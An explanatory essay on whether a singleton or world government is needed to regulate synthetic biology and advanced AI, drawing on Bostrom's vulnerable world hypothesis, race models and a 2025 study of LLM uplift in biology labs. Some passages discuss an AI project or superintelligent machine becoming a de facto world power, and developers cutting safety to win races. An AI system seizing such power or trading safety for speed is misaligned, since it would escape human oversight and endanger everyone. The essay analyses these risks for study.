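# World government, global coordination and the control of synthetic biology and advanced AI

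## What is a singleton, and what is claimed for it?

A singleton is a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. A world government, meaning a single political authority over all states with power to make and enforce law, would be the most familiar kind, though none has ever existed. Some writers on existential risk (the risk of events that would destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects) argue that only a singleton, or coordination nearly as strong, could regulate two technologies well: synthetic biology, which is the design and construction of genetic material, and advanced artificial intelligence. Both could bring large benefits, but they might also let a single state or a small group do harm on a global scale. The argument for a singleton begins with the problem that states make rules only inside their own borders, so a dangerous project can start in whichever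 country has the weakest rules.

### Bostrom's definition

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, borrowed the set theory term for a set with exactly one member to describe a world with a single agency at the top. This agency would have two powers that the United Nations lacks. It could prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and it could exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

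The definition leaves open what the agency consists of. It could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine, an AI far more capable than any human, if nobody else could threaten it or thwart its plans. Bostrom also allows for singletons without a government. All advanced cultures might come to hold the same basic values, or a single moral code might spread across the world. The code he has in mind tells its followers to favour other followers. Once enough people obey it, and can monitor one another well enough to enforce it, the holdouts do better by joining, and eventually everyone does. If the code prescribes enough to produce coordinated, goal-directed behaviour across world society, Bostrom counts the result as an agency.

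The concept is therefore much wider than world government, but it is stricter in one respect, because a government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if there were independent space colonies within reach. A singleton could contain as much variety as a liberal democracy does, and a machine singleton might enforce a few background conditions and otherwise go almost unnoticed.

All these arrangements can solve global coordination problems, in which parties acting separately produce an outcome that most of them would have preferred to avoid. Arms races are Bostrom's leading example. He says singletons could be good, bad or neutral, and thinks it more likely than not that life originating on Earth will eventually form one. His main historical evidence is the long trend from hunter-gatherer bands through chiefdoms and city-states to nation states and international bodies. He is extrapolating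 from this trend, and the step to a singleton would differ in kind from the earlier steps, each of which left rivals in place.

If a singleton is whatever can solve global coordination problems, and regulating a technology worldwide is such a problem, then "regulation needs a singleton" is almost true by definition. The claim still has some content because a singleton must also have the two powers. A body that controlled pathogen research and AI chips but left taxes, borders and armies to states might solve the problem without being a singleton. Anyone who makes the claim therefore has to explain which arrangements would fail to solve the problem, and why.

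### The older argument over world government

People disputed the merits of world government long before either technology existed. Dante wanted a universal monarch to judge disputes between kings. Hobbes, who held that individuals need a sovereign over them, saw much less reason for a sovereign over states, because states protect their subjects' industry even while at odds with each other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006), Kant's ideal was a world republic, but he thought it unattainable in the conditions of his time and proposed a federation of free republics that would keep their sovereignty. He rejected a universal monarchy outright, arguing that laws lose their force as a government extends its range and that the resulting "soulless despotism" eventually collapses into anarchy.

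The idea of world government had its strongest modern revival after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Atomic scientists lobbied for a federal world government with control of atomic energy among its main functions. In 1946 Albert Einstein called for a world government with sole control of offensive weapons, and the United World Federalists, founded in 1947, wanted to turn the United Nations into a federation with power over armaments. The Soviet Union saw the Western plans as an attempt to impose American capitalism on the world, and the movement's goal became infeasible.

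The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts critics' objections to world government into three kinds: that it is impossible to establish, undesirable, or unnecessary. Kant's worry that laws weaken with distance raises a further doubt about whether a world government, once established, could make people obey. This doubt matters a good deal for biology and AI.

### The claim and its three parts

Stuart Armstrong briefly stated the modern version of the claim in *Singleton*, a 2013 post on the discussion forum LessWrong. He wrote that a single world government "or at least greater global coordination" would improve matters for most large existential risks. The risk of nuclear war would fade, he argued, a comprehensive strategy against pandemics would replace a mess of national priorities, and workable regulation of technologies such as synthetic biology or AI would become "at least conceivable".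 Armstrong used "singleton" to mean a world government. When a reader pointed out that Bostrom's concept is much broader, the reply was that world government is the main version relevant in the short term.

A commenter below the post goes further, writing that regulating synthetic biology and AI is "essentially impossible without a singleton or extreme global coordination". Armstrong claims only that a singleton would make regulation conceivable, and a conceivable regulation may still fail. The commenter rules out anything less than a singleton or extreme coordination. Readers who combine the two claims can easily conclude that a singleton would regulate these technologies successfully, though neither Armstrong nor the commenter says so. It helps to separate the claims that a singleton is necessary, that it is sufficient, and that it would do more good than harm.

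Necessity is the claim that nothing weaker works. In support, the reply argues that many countries manage their forests decently, while overfishing has devastated an international commons, because protecting fish requires international cooperation. Another reader objected that a government can divide a forest into plots and hold one logging company responsible for each, whereas fishing requires quotas, which even a single government finds hard to enforce. On that view, the difference has more to do with how each resource can be managed than with the number of governments. The reply's other examples also fit its conclusion poorly. It cites the reduction of CFCs (the refrigerant gases that destroy ozone) and acid rain, the World Health Organization's record on pandemics, and the rules on fissile material. It rates all of these as at least passable, and separate states achieved them all. If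 necessity holds for synthetic biology and AI, something about these technologies must make them harder to control than CFCs or uranium, which the reply asserts with an "of course" and no argument. Bostrom later supplied the kind of argument needed in his vulnerable world hypothesis, the idea that some technologies would by default destroy the civilisation that invents them.

Sufficiency is the claim that a singleton, once in place, would regulate these technologies successfully. The reader whose question prompted the reply doubted this, arguing that a world government would inherit secession, revolution, ethnic conflict and terrorism, and would turn wars between states into struggles between interest groups inside one state. Existing governments, even rich democratic ones, mishandle predictable weather and earthquakes along known fault lines, and the reader saw no reason why a larger one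 would cope better with a pandemic. The answer in the thread was that warring political parties are generally less dangerous than warring nations. That may well be right, but it doesn't address whether a world police force could find one laboratory among many thousands. Bostrom's definition does not settle this either, because getting states to act together and catching a lone offender are different abilities.

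Net value is the claim that a singleton would be worth its risks. Armstrong did not assume this. He wrote that a stable world tyranny with mass surveillance would itself be an existential catastrophe, so whether to favour more global coordination depends on how likely such a tyranny is. He proposed today's developed democracies as the minimum standard for an acceptable regime. Bostrom makes a similar point about scale, noting that the whole civilisation goes bad if a singleton does, whereas other states remain when a single state goes bad.

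Each of the three claims could be true or false regardless of the others. A singleton might be the only thing that works and still be too dangerous to build, in which case the world would have to accept poor regulation. Or a singleton might work, but something much less drastic might work nearly as well.

### What each technology needs

A singleton could be necessary to control synthetic biology but not AI, or the reverse, because the two technologies require such different inputs. Armstrong's sentence and the reply both name them together, as if the same answer applied to both.

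Synthetic biology allows researchers to write genetic material. DNA stores instructions in a string of four kinds of chemical letter. A researcher can compose a string on a computer, send the file to a company that assembles the molecule, and insert the DNA that arrives by post into a cell, which then carries out the instructions. Researchers use these methods to make medicines and develop vaccines. They can also make pathogens. In 2002 a group at Stony Brook University in New York announced that it had built infectious poliovirus from ordered DNA, without a natural sample of the virus. Synthetic biology is therefore a dual-use technology, meaning that its legitimate and harmful uses draw on the same knowledge, materials and equipment. Companies in many countries sell DNA for cents per letter, and universities and hospitals everywhere have most of the equipment needed. Living things also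 copy themselves, so a tiny quantity can become a large one. Practical laboratory skill is scarcer and remains a real barrier, but border controls can't stop it from spreading.

Frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems of the day, depends on far bulkier equipment, namely large numbers of specialised chips. A modern AI model is an enormous set of numbers, and training adjusts them through repeated small corrections until the model performs well. Developers count the arithmetic this takes in floating-point operations, or FLOP, and call the total training compute. European Union law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. A specialised AI chip of the 2023 generation performs about 10^15 operations a second at its peak and perhaps 40% of that in practice, so a run of 10^25 FLOP would take one chip roughly 800 years, or ten thousand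 chips about a month. The largest runs since then have used considerably more compute.

Chips in such numbers cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more, fill large buildings and draw as much power as a town. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of these chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures the great majority of the most advanced ones, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print their finest circuits. The designs, the chips and the machines are all chokepoints, meaning scarce inputs that others can use to control a technology because few companies supply them. AI is as dual-use as biology, since the same chips can train a model for drug discovery or for breaking into computer networks, but inspectors can look for the large buildings that house the chips.

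However, this concentration applies to training, not to everything after it. A finished model is a file, and anyone who obtains a copy can run it on a small fraction of the hardware used to train it. Better training methods also steadily reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. In that respect, AI is becoming more like biology.

### How much coordination is there short of a singleton?

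To test necessity, one has to know what the weaker options are. They form a rough scale.

| Step | Example | What the step adds |
|---|---|---|
| National rules | The United States makes laboratories register before they may hold certain dangerous pathogens | One state binds everyone within its borders |
| Supplier agreements | Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, a group of DNA companies, agree to screen orders and customers | Sellers in several countries turn away the same buyers |
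| Treaties without verification | The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons but has no inspectors | States give each other a legal promise |
| Verified treaties | The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 provides for inspections of chemical plants | Members can check whether others keep the promise |
| Treaties enforced on non-members | The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricts trade in ozone-destroying chemicals with countries outside it | Staying out carries a price |
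| One dominant power | The United States alone had atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949 | One state or project may be able to impose rules on the rest |
| World government | None so far; Einstein's proposal of 1946 describes one | A single authority makes and enforces law for everyone |

A dominant power becomes a singleton only when it can keep everyone else from catching up. The United States did not prevent this in the late 1940s, and the Soviet Union tested its own atomic bomb in 1949. Bostrom thought that a decisive lead in AI might allow a power to stay dominant. In *AGI and World Government*, Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, considers whether the first project to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most intellectual work) could become a de facto world government. If the project were private, its chief executive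 might become a dictator, and if not, the company's largest shareholders would hold power.

The reply on LessWrong included the phrase "or extreme global coordination", which covers a wide range of arrangements. Strong global coordination means that separate states accept rules which others verify and enforce, even where vital security interests are at stake. It falls just above the Montreal Protocol on the scale. The Protocol has real enforcement, but it regulates refrigerants and similar chemicals, which few states consider vital to their security. None of the treaties in the table reaches the level of strong global coordination.

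One reader of Armstrong's post tried to describe what controlling existential risk would take, given that every country contains some people who care about it and others who do not. Either the careful people would have to prevail reliably in every country, or dangerous work would have to be visible worldwide. In the second case, careful people in one country could work with other states to stop a violation and punish it heavily enough to deter the next. The same reader imagined a "non-sovereign singleton" confined to existential risks, loosely modelled on the medieval Catholic Church, which collected tithes across Europe while its kingdoms fought each other. Such a body would leave states far more independence than a world government would. The reader asked whether it could stop two members at war with each other from organising dangerous research, but could not answer.

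## Why might separate states fail to control these technologies?

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) is the fullest attempt to explain why some technologies might defeat the controls that separate states have applied to CFCs and uranium. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. The balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not yet drawn one, which Bostrom attributes to luck, and it cannot return a ball to the urn.

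Bostrom's main illustration is an alternative history of the atomic bomb. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make, and only nine states have nuclear weapons. Nobody knew that bombs would be difficult to make until physicists had done the research. Bostrom imagines that physicists in the 1930s had instead discovered that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. The United States could have banned nuclear physics, but scientists elsewhere would have made the same discovery. It could have confiscated glass and batteries, but people would have hidden some. Bostrom expects that nihilists, extortionists and the merely curious would then have destroyed many cities.

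### The premises of the argument

Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technological development continues, people will eventually gain capabilities "that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless civilisation moves far enough away from what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition.

Bostrom defines devastation as an event at least as bad as killing 15% of the world's people or cutting world economic output by more than half for over a decade. Today, 15% would be about 1.2 billion people. As a share of humanity, that is more than double the combined toll of the two world wars and the 1918 influenza pandemic. Bostrom sets the threshold below extinction because he is asking when the danger would outweigh reasonable objections to drastic remedies. Someone who values national sovereignty, for example, might still prefer a world government to a nuclear holocaust.

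The semi-anarchic default condition has three features. First, states have a limited capacity for preventive policing, so they cannot reliably detect and stop an individual or small group preparing an act that almost everyone opposes. Second, the capacity for global governance is limited, so no mechanism reliably solves coordination problems when states' vital security interests are at stake. Third, motives vary widely. Many people and governments act largely from self-interest, and a few actors, whom Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them.

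Bostrom then asks which of these conditions people could change. Halting all technological development would require invention to stop nearly everywhere, and he would consider the resulting stagnation an existential catastrophe in itself. Slowing particular lines of research or developing protective technologies first can buy time, but he thinks neither is a general solution. He thinks changing human motives worldwide is even less promising. The remaining options are policing and governance, and he concludes that a general ability to survive black balls requires much more of both.

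He regards the truth of the hypothesis as an open question, although he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. His conclusion concerns a *general* ability to cope with whatever comes out of the urn. He accepts that narrower measures can deal with particular dangers, and controls on uranium and plutonium are an example. The necessity claim for synthetic biology and AI therefore depends on whether their dangers are as hard to control as glass and batteries or more like enriched uranium.

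Even a vulnerable world might not need a singleton in the full sense. Bostrom asks only for institutions that can settle disputes when failing to settle them would devastate civilisation. He adds that, in theory, one superpower would do if it were dominant enough to impose a solution on everyone in an emergency.

### Four kinds of vulnerability

Bostrom sorts the possible black balls by who would do the damage and why.

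| Type | Who causes the devastation | Bostrom's illustration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Responsible actors who misjudge a hidden risk | A physics experiment unexpectedly converts the planet into "strange matter" |
| 1 | A few individuals or small groups with easy access to mass destruction | Nuclear bombs made from glass, metal and a battery |
| 2a | Powerful actors, usually states, with strong incentives to cause or risk destruction | A nuclear standoff in which whoever strikes first survives |
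| 2b | A great many ordinary actors, each doing slight damage for some private gain | A climate several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide than the real one |

Biological weapons can fall under two of these types. A pathogen that a small group could make and release would be a type 1 vulnerability. The weapon needn't be very easy to make if it does enough damage. Bostrom imagines a semi-skilled team of five who need a year to make a weapon. Most cities would probably survive in a world full of such teams if each made one small nuclear bomb, but a single team could kill billions if it made a pathogen deadly enough to do so after one release. Biological weapons held by states could instead be a type 2a vulnerability if some advance gave governments a strong reason to use them first.

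Bostrom classifies a race to build superintelligent AI as type 2a, because the leading developer might have to choose between launching its system before it is safe and losing its lead to someone willing to take greater risks. He illustrates this with the Manhattan Project. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and calculations showed that it would not. If the calculations had instead given a 1% chance of ignition, and ten more years of study would have settled the matter, the project's leaders would presumably have wanted to wait. But they would also have feared that Hitler would not wait, and they might have gone ahead. AI could also create a type 1 problem if a model that made mass killing easy became available for anyone to copy.

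Type 0 weakens the case for a singleton, because Bostrom defines it as a case where the people in charge would go ahead even if they were well coordinated, since they have the facts wrong. In 1954 American scientists expected the Castle Bravo thermonuclear test to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one of the bomb's two lithium isotopes would contribute nothing. A world government's scientists could make a similar mistake about an AI system.

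For the other types, the remedy depends on whether the danger comes from states or individuals. States that police their own citizens perfectly can still go to war with each other, so a type 2a vulnerability calls for global governance. A type 1 vulnerability calls for preventive policing, and if the weapon is a pandemic pathogen, every state has to provide it. Bostrom argues that one government's refusal would endanger everyone, even if that government was otherwise admirable and refused out of respect for its citizens' privacy.

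### One attacker, one lax state

Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual and cannot be deterred. If exactly one in a million does, and a million people are able to carry out an attack, the chance that at least one of them is willing is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 63%. If only ten thousand people are able, the chance is about 1%.

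The one-in-a-million figure is a guess that no survey supports. The residual is clearly not empty, since both the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda sought biological and nuclear weapons. The calculation also assumes that people with the necessary skills are as likely to want mass destruction as anyone else, but years of scientific training may well filter out people who want it. If each willing and able person had only a one in ten chance of succeeding, the 63% would fall to about 10%. Even so, the arithmetic shows that keeping the number of capable people in the thousands, rather than the millions, would greatly reduce the need for preventive policing.

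If each of 195 states has a 99% chance of keeping its controls intact over some period, and failures are independent, the chance that all of them hold is 0.99^195, or about 14%. With 99.9% reliability, it rises to about 82%. For a 99% chance that no state fails, each would have to be about 99.995% reliable.

These figures exaggerate the problem somewhat. Many states have few advanced laboratories, and a lapse does no harm unless an attacker exploits it. More importantly, a state that refuses to impose controls counts the same in this calculation as one that tries and fails. A world government could overrule the refusal, but if it governed through 195 provinces and each had a 1% chance of a lapse, the chance of avoiding any lapse would again be 14%.

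The size of the residual is also uncertain. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković objects that Bostrom treats it as fixed, and proposes that totalitarianism creates a significant part of it. He names this effect after Ye Wenjie, an astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. Ćirković fears a vicious circle in which surveillance gradually becomes totalitarian, radicalises more people and so increases the danger that justified it. He recommends limiting totalitarian movements and deradicalising the people they have damaged.

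Bostrom had already argued that shrinking the residual would achieve little, estimating that halving it would cut type 1 risk by only 5% or 10%. Nobody knows how destructive the next technology will be, so devastating civilisation might take thousands of willing attackers or just one. If the number required is equally likely to fall anywhere on a logarithmic scale spanning three to six powers of ten, halving the residual matters only when the full group would have been large enough and half of it would not. A factor of two covers about 0.3 of a power of ten, which is 5% to 10% of the range.

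This is a good reply to Ćirković's remedy, but the same reasoning also weakens the case for his fear. If surveillance doubled the residual, it would add only 5 to 10 percentage points of risk, and even a tenfold increase would add only 17 to 33. The vicious circle is possible, but nobody has shown that its effect would be large. Ćirković cites a novel and scholarship on totalitarian ideology, neither of which contains a number.

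### Mistakes by people who mean well

Control can fail even when no one is malicious. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group of actors who all want the common good, each of whom could alone take a step that would affect everyone. They show that if each actor follows their own judgment, someone will take the step more often than is best, which they call the unilateralist's curse. Armstrong (2016) begins *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* with the similar "winner's curse" in auctions, where the winner has outbid everyone else and so may have paid too much.

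Suppose that publishing a way to make a virus more contagious would do net harm, worth −1 on some scale. Several laboratories independently estimate this value, and their errors follow a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. A laboratory publishes if its estimate is above zero, which requires an error of more than +1 and happens about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one laboratory publishes is about 58% with five laboratories and about 82% with ten. Adding laboratories raises the risk even if all are equally careful, because the most optimistic one determines whether the method is published.

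Bostrom gives a real example of this. In the late 1970s the American magazine *The Progressive* published secrets about the hydrogen bomb despite a legal challenge from the US Department of Energy. Howard Morland, who wrote the article, believed that secrecy helped perpetuate such weapons. He may have been right, but a few people made a choice that affected everyone.

As a remedy, Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", which would discourage people from acting alone, and discuss three models for implementing it. In the example, if the five laboratories agreed to follow a majority vote, three would have to make the same mistake, and the chance of publication would fall from 58% to about 3%. They could arrange such a vote without a world government. A world government would improve on a single laboratory only if it drew on several independent judgments, because one that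 relied on a single expert committee would also be wrong 16% of the time.

Requiring everyone's consent can block good research as easily as unilateral action can release bad research. If publication were actually worth +1 and each of the five laboratories had a veto, all five would approve it only 42% of the time.

Critics think the unilateralist's curse is weaker than it looks. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a LessWrong post, argues that the curse does not afflict all agents, because rational ones allow for their own fallibility. If each laboratory published only when its estimate exceeded 1 instead of 0, the chance that any of the five would publish would fall from 58% to 11%. But this requires the most optimistic laboratory to be as modest as the rest. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* notes that Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg concede that history does not clearly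 favour conformity. This is a strong reason not to apply the principle to science in general, but a weaker one where a single publication could lead to a pandemic, because history offers few such cases to learn from.

### Racing to build AI

Developers of AI may see the risks clearly and still take them. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this situation as a race between *n* teams. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The AI works with probability equal to the winning team's *s*, and otherwise it causes a disaster.

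A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. If *e* is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and if it is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

In the simplest case, no team knows its own capability or any other team's. If one of the *n* teams cuts its safety level *s* by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, where μ measures how much differences in ability matter. Each extra win is worth *se* to it, where *e* is the enmity between teams. But the cut also makes the 1/*n* of races it would have won anyway more dangerous, which reduces its expected payoff by ε/*n*. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = μ/(*en*), so the risk of disaster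 is 1 − μ/(*en*), or zero if μ is at least *en*. More teams and more enmity both increase the risk. A larger μ reduces it, because a team then gains less by cutting precautions.

When everyone knows everyone's capability, the size of the leader's advantage, Δ, becomes decisive. If the leader's safety level is *s*, the runner-up can win by lowering its own safety to *s* − Δ. Winning this way has an expected value of *s* − Δ for the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is the level of enmity between them. The leader can therefore deter the runner-up only by keeping *s* no higher than Δ/*e*. At full enmity (*e* = 1), a leader with an advantage of 0.3 can maintain a safety level of only 0.3 without being overtaken, and has a 70% chance of causing a disaster.

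In the intermediate case, teams know only their own capability, and the weaker ones gamble more. The formulas give these risks of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity *e* | Maximum capability μ | Nobody knows any capabilities | Teams know their own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

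Surprisingly, information usually makes the race more dangerous. Ignorance is safest in every row. Full knowledge is worst in the first three, because a leader who can see a close rival cuts precautions to stay ahead. In the last row, where enmity is low and capability counts for little, full knowledge is safer than each team knowing only about itself.

Governments that reveal how far their AI projects have got, and do nothing else, could therefore make a race worse. This result does not count against inspections under an agreement, because the teams in the model cannot make binding promises. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, merging projects and agreeing to move away from the dangerous equilibrium, all of which are possible without a world government.

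The model can't show how large the danger is, since nobody has measured enmity or μ for real AI companies or states. It also assumes that each team knows how much risk it is taking and has no reason to hurry except its rivals, so a single team would choose complete safety. A real monopolist could have other reasons to hurry and could misjudge the danger. In the first row, two hostile teams with no information about capabilities run no risk, so competition does not lead to disaster under every set of assumptions.

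### How many people could make a pathogen?

The risk from small groups depends heavily on how many people are capable of an attack, and AI might increase that number. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. One group of 77 could use large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) and the internet, while the other 76 could use only the internet. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked in a real laboratory on tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody gave them protocols or taught them the techniques. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without their usual safety classifiers.

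The study mainly tested whether participants could complete three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a modified virus of a kind used in gene therapy. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). About 69% of the AI group succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55% of the others, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 individual steps that the researchers tracked. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models often suggested wrong DNA sequences and reagents, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

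This is the best public evidence on the question, but it is thin. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people succeeded in either group that they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. They also supplied the laboratory and materials and tested each task separately, so no participant had to carry out a whole project. A real attacker would find it harder in those respects. But the models they tested are now more than a year old, and people are getting better at using AI. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case.

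If we multiply the number of capable people by 2.62, the top of their range, ten thousand become about 26,000, not millions, and the chance that at least one is willing rises from 1% to 2.6%. Using the figure this way is a crude assumption, and the trial only covered novices. Trained biologists can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question, and Hong and colleagues suggest that this may explain why AI has helped experienced researchers more. A malicious biologist with an AI assistant may therefore be more dangerous than a malicious amateur.

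AI developers' results look more worrying. Hong and colleagues cite 2026 publications by OpenAI and Anthropic among their examples of strong performance on tests of biological knowledge, and the best models outperform experts on some tests of planning and troubleshooting experiments. But a model that answers an expert's questions correctly may not help a novice who would never think to ask them or couldn't carry out the answers in a laboratory. The tests therefore can't show how many more people could make a pathogen. The trial can't show what models released after August 2025 would add, and neither measures how many people want to do harm.

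The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in a blog post also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, doubts that small groups are becoming more dangerous. He had yet to see data showing such a trend for guns, bombs, germs, hacking or anything else. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone could kill no more people than someone 200 or 2,000 years ago. He also quotes Anders Sandberg, one of the three people who described the unilateralist's curse. Sandberg looked for a strong trend in damage by small actors and did not find one.

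The best reply to Hanson is that a single discovery can matter more than a trend. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) recalls that Admiral William Leahy, a senior American officer who knew explosives well, insisted that the atomic bomb would never go off. A graph of earlier explosives would have supported him. But this reply makes the hypothesis harder to test, because the absence of a trend no longer counts against it. Hanson's point is a good answer to people who say the world is already becoming more vulnerable, but Bostrom's paper does not claim this.

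### Is invention really like drawing from an urn?

In Bostrom's urn metaphor, nobody knows the colour of a ball before drawing it. Ćirković thinks real technologies are more predictable, because engineers build them from technologies they already understand. He proposes mapping possible technologies, like the "tech trees" in strategy games, so that people can identify the dangerous ones, the black balls, in advance and avoid them. Bostrom, who favours slowing dangerous lines of research where possible, could accept much of this. But a good map would also help an attacker, and Bostrom warns that studying risks can itself spread dangerous information. A map also wouldn't stop governments from pursuing the technologies it marks as dangerous.

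Nielsen contrasts the vulnerable world with a "friendly world", in which people are extremely unlikely to gain capabilities that make their destruction nearly inevitable, even without better policing or governance. He sees a range of possibilities between the two. He also argues that physics and existing technology do not fully determine whether a recipe for catastrophe exists. For example, whether a pathogen can cause a pandemic depends partly on how well people's immune systems respond to it. A society may therefore be able to use protective technology to become less vulnerable without changing who governs it.

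Bostrom's framework allows for this, because he says a vulnerability ends once people can afford to stop the technology from doing unacceptable damage. But the protection has to come in time. Nielsen doesn't think ignorance of a danger is reassuring either. He imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and magnesium sands. Its inhabitants would hardly know what fire was until their chemistry became quite advanced, and then any of them could set the whole surface alight.

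David Manheim, in *The Fragile World Hypothesis* (2020), argues that civilisation could collapse without any black ball, because some kinds of complexity are themselves a source of risk. Failures that would be tolerable on their own might interact. Surveillance of laboratories would do little about this, and a global authority might increase the risk if it tied the world's systems more closely together. A world can be both fragile and vulnerable, so Manheim's argument is not evidence against Bostrom's, but it makes devoting all resources to protection from black balls harder to justify. Manheim compares research to a search through dangerous territory, in which too much caution forfeits the benefits of advanced technology and too little risks catastrophe. Finding the right balance requires knowing how common black balls are.

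Bostrom thinks it would be reckless to respond to this uncertainty by waiting until a specific danger appears before building stronger institutions. Negotiations between states can take decades, and the superpowers never got rid of their nuclear arsenals even though both sides accepted that the danger was real. A biological discovery might be misused within days of publication. He acknowledges that the Montreal Protocol dealt successfully with ozone depletion, but states had years to respond to that problem, and no one was trying to make it worse.

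Hanson also has a more general worry, based on the legal saying that bad cases make bad law. Policies designed around unlikely, extreme scenarios may turn out badly, and in some extreme scenarios stronger governance causes the disaster. He complains that Bostrom looks for neglected benefits of governance but not for neglected harms. Bostrom replies that the harms are already well known and that he is only adding one consideration to the balance. He says its weight is roughly proportional to the probability that the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, which he does not estimate.

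## Would a world government be able to prevent misuse?

Bostrom's remedy combines preventive policing with strong global governance, and a world government would automatically provide only the governance. It could forbid its provinces to build weapons or race each other, but it would still have to find the one person preparing an attack in a laboratory or a spare room. National governments already face that problem within their own borders. Bostrom notes that many states try to prevent murder on their territory, yet people still commit it. Societies survive a low murder rate, but they might not survive engineered pandemics at the same rate.

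Policing could also improve without a world government. If every state reliably detected and stopped plots on its own territory, and none defected, nobody would need a common government to prevent misuse by individuals. Bostrom accepts that policing alone would deal with some dangers, and he sees states' capacity to monitor their citizens growing much faster than anything resembling global governance. A common government would matter mainly for dealing with states that refuse or cheat. It might also matter because well-policed states can still go to war. Bostrom observes that the bloodiest wars between states depended on governments that were good at taxation, conscription and propaganda.

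He concludes that policing and governance together would be enough to handle most vulnerabilities. However, he specifies that the policing must be "extremely effective", which makes the conclusion nearly true by definition. The remaining question is whether a government of any size could police that well.

### Would wars between states become civil wars?

Ending war between states seems to be the most certain benefit of unification. The reader who challenged Armstrong under *Singleton* doubted even that, and expected civil conflicts to replace wars between states. The reply was that party strife is less dangerous than war between nations, and that revolutions are uncommon, "especially in well-designed political systems".

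A world government would not necessarily end large-scale war, because it could still face civil wars. The political scientists James Fearon and David Laitin counted 127 civil wars between 1945 and 1999, which killed at least 16 million people, and 25 wars between states, which killed about 3 million. China's Taiping Rebellion (1850–64), a civil war within a single empire, may have killed more people than the First World War. Most recent civil wars have broken out in poor, weakly governed countries, and a world government would have to govern all of those countries.

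The reply is stronger on arms races. The United States and the Soviet Union built tens of thousands of nuclear warheads without fighting each other directly, whereas rival parties in a stable democracy don't run rival weapons programmes. A world government that held together would remove the main reason for states to develop biological weapons or rush out an unsafe AI system. If it broke apart, though, each faction could seize whatever the government had kept for itself. Bostrom recalls that the leaders of the August 1991 coup against Mikhail Gorbachev at one point held all three of the Soviet Union's nuclear briefcases. He also suggests that a global institution might keep a nuclear arsenal in case anyone tried to break out of a ban. Factions in a world civil war would have an obvious reason to seize that arsenal.

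The reply's other evidence was that nations look after their forests better than the world looks after its fish. The reader who objected to this comparison also asked whether fish fare better in waters under one government, or in places like the Great Lakes, where governments cooperate well, but nobody in the thread answered.

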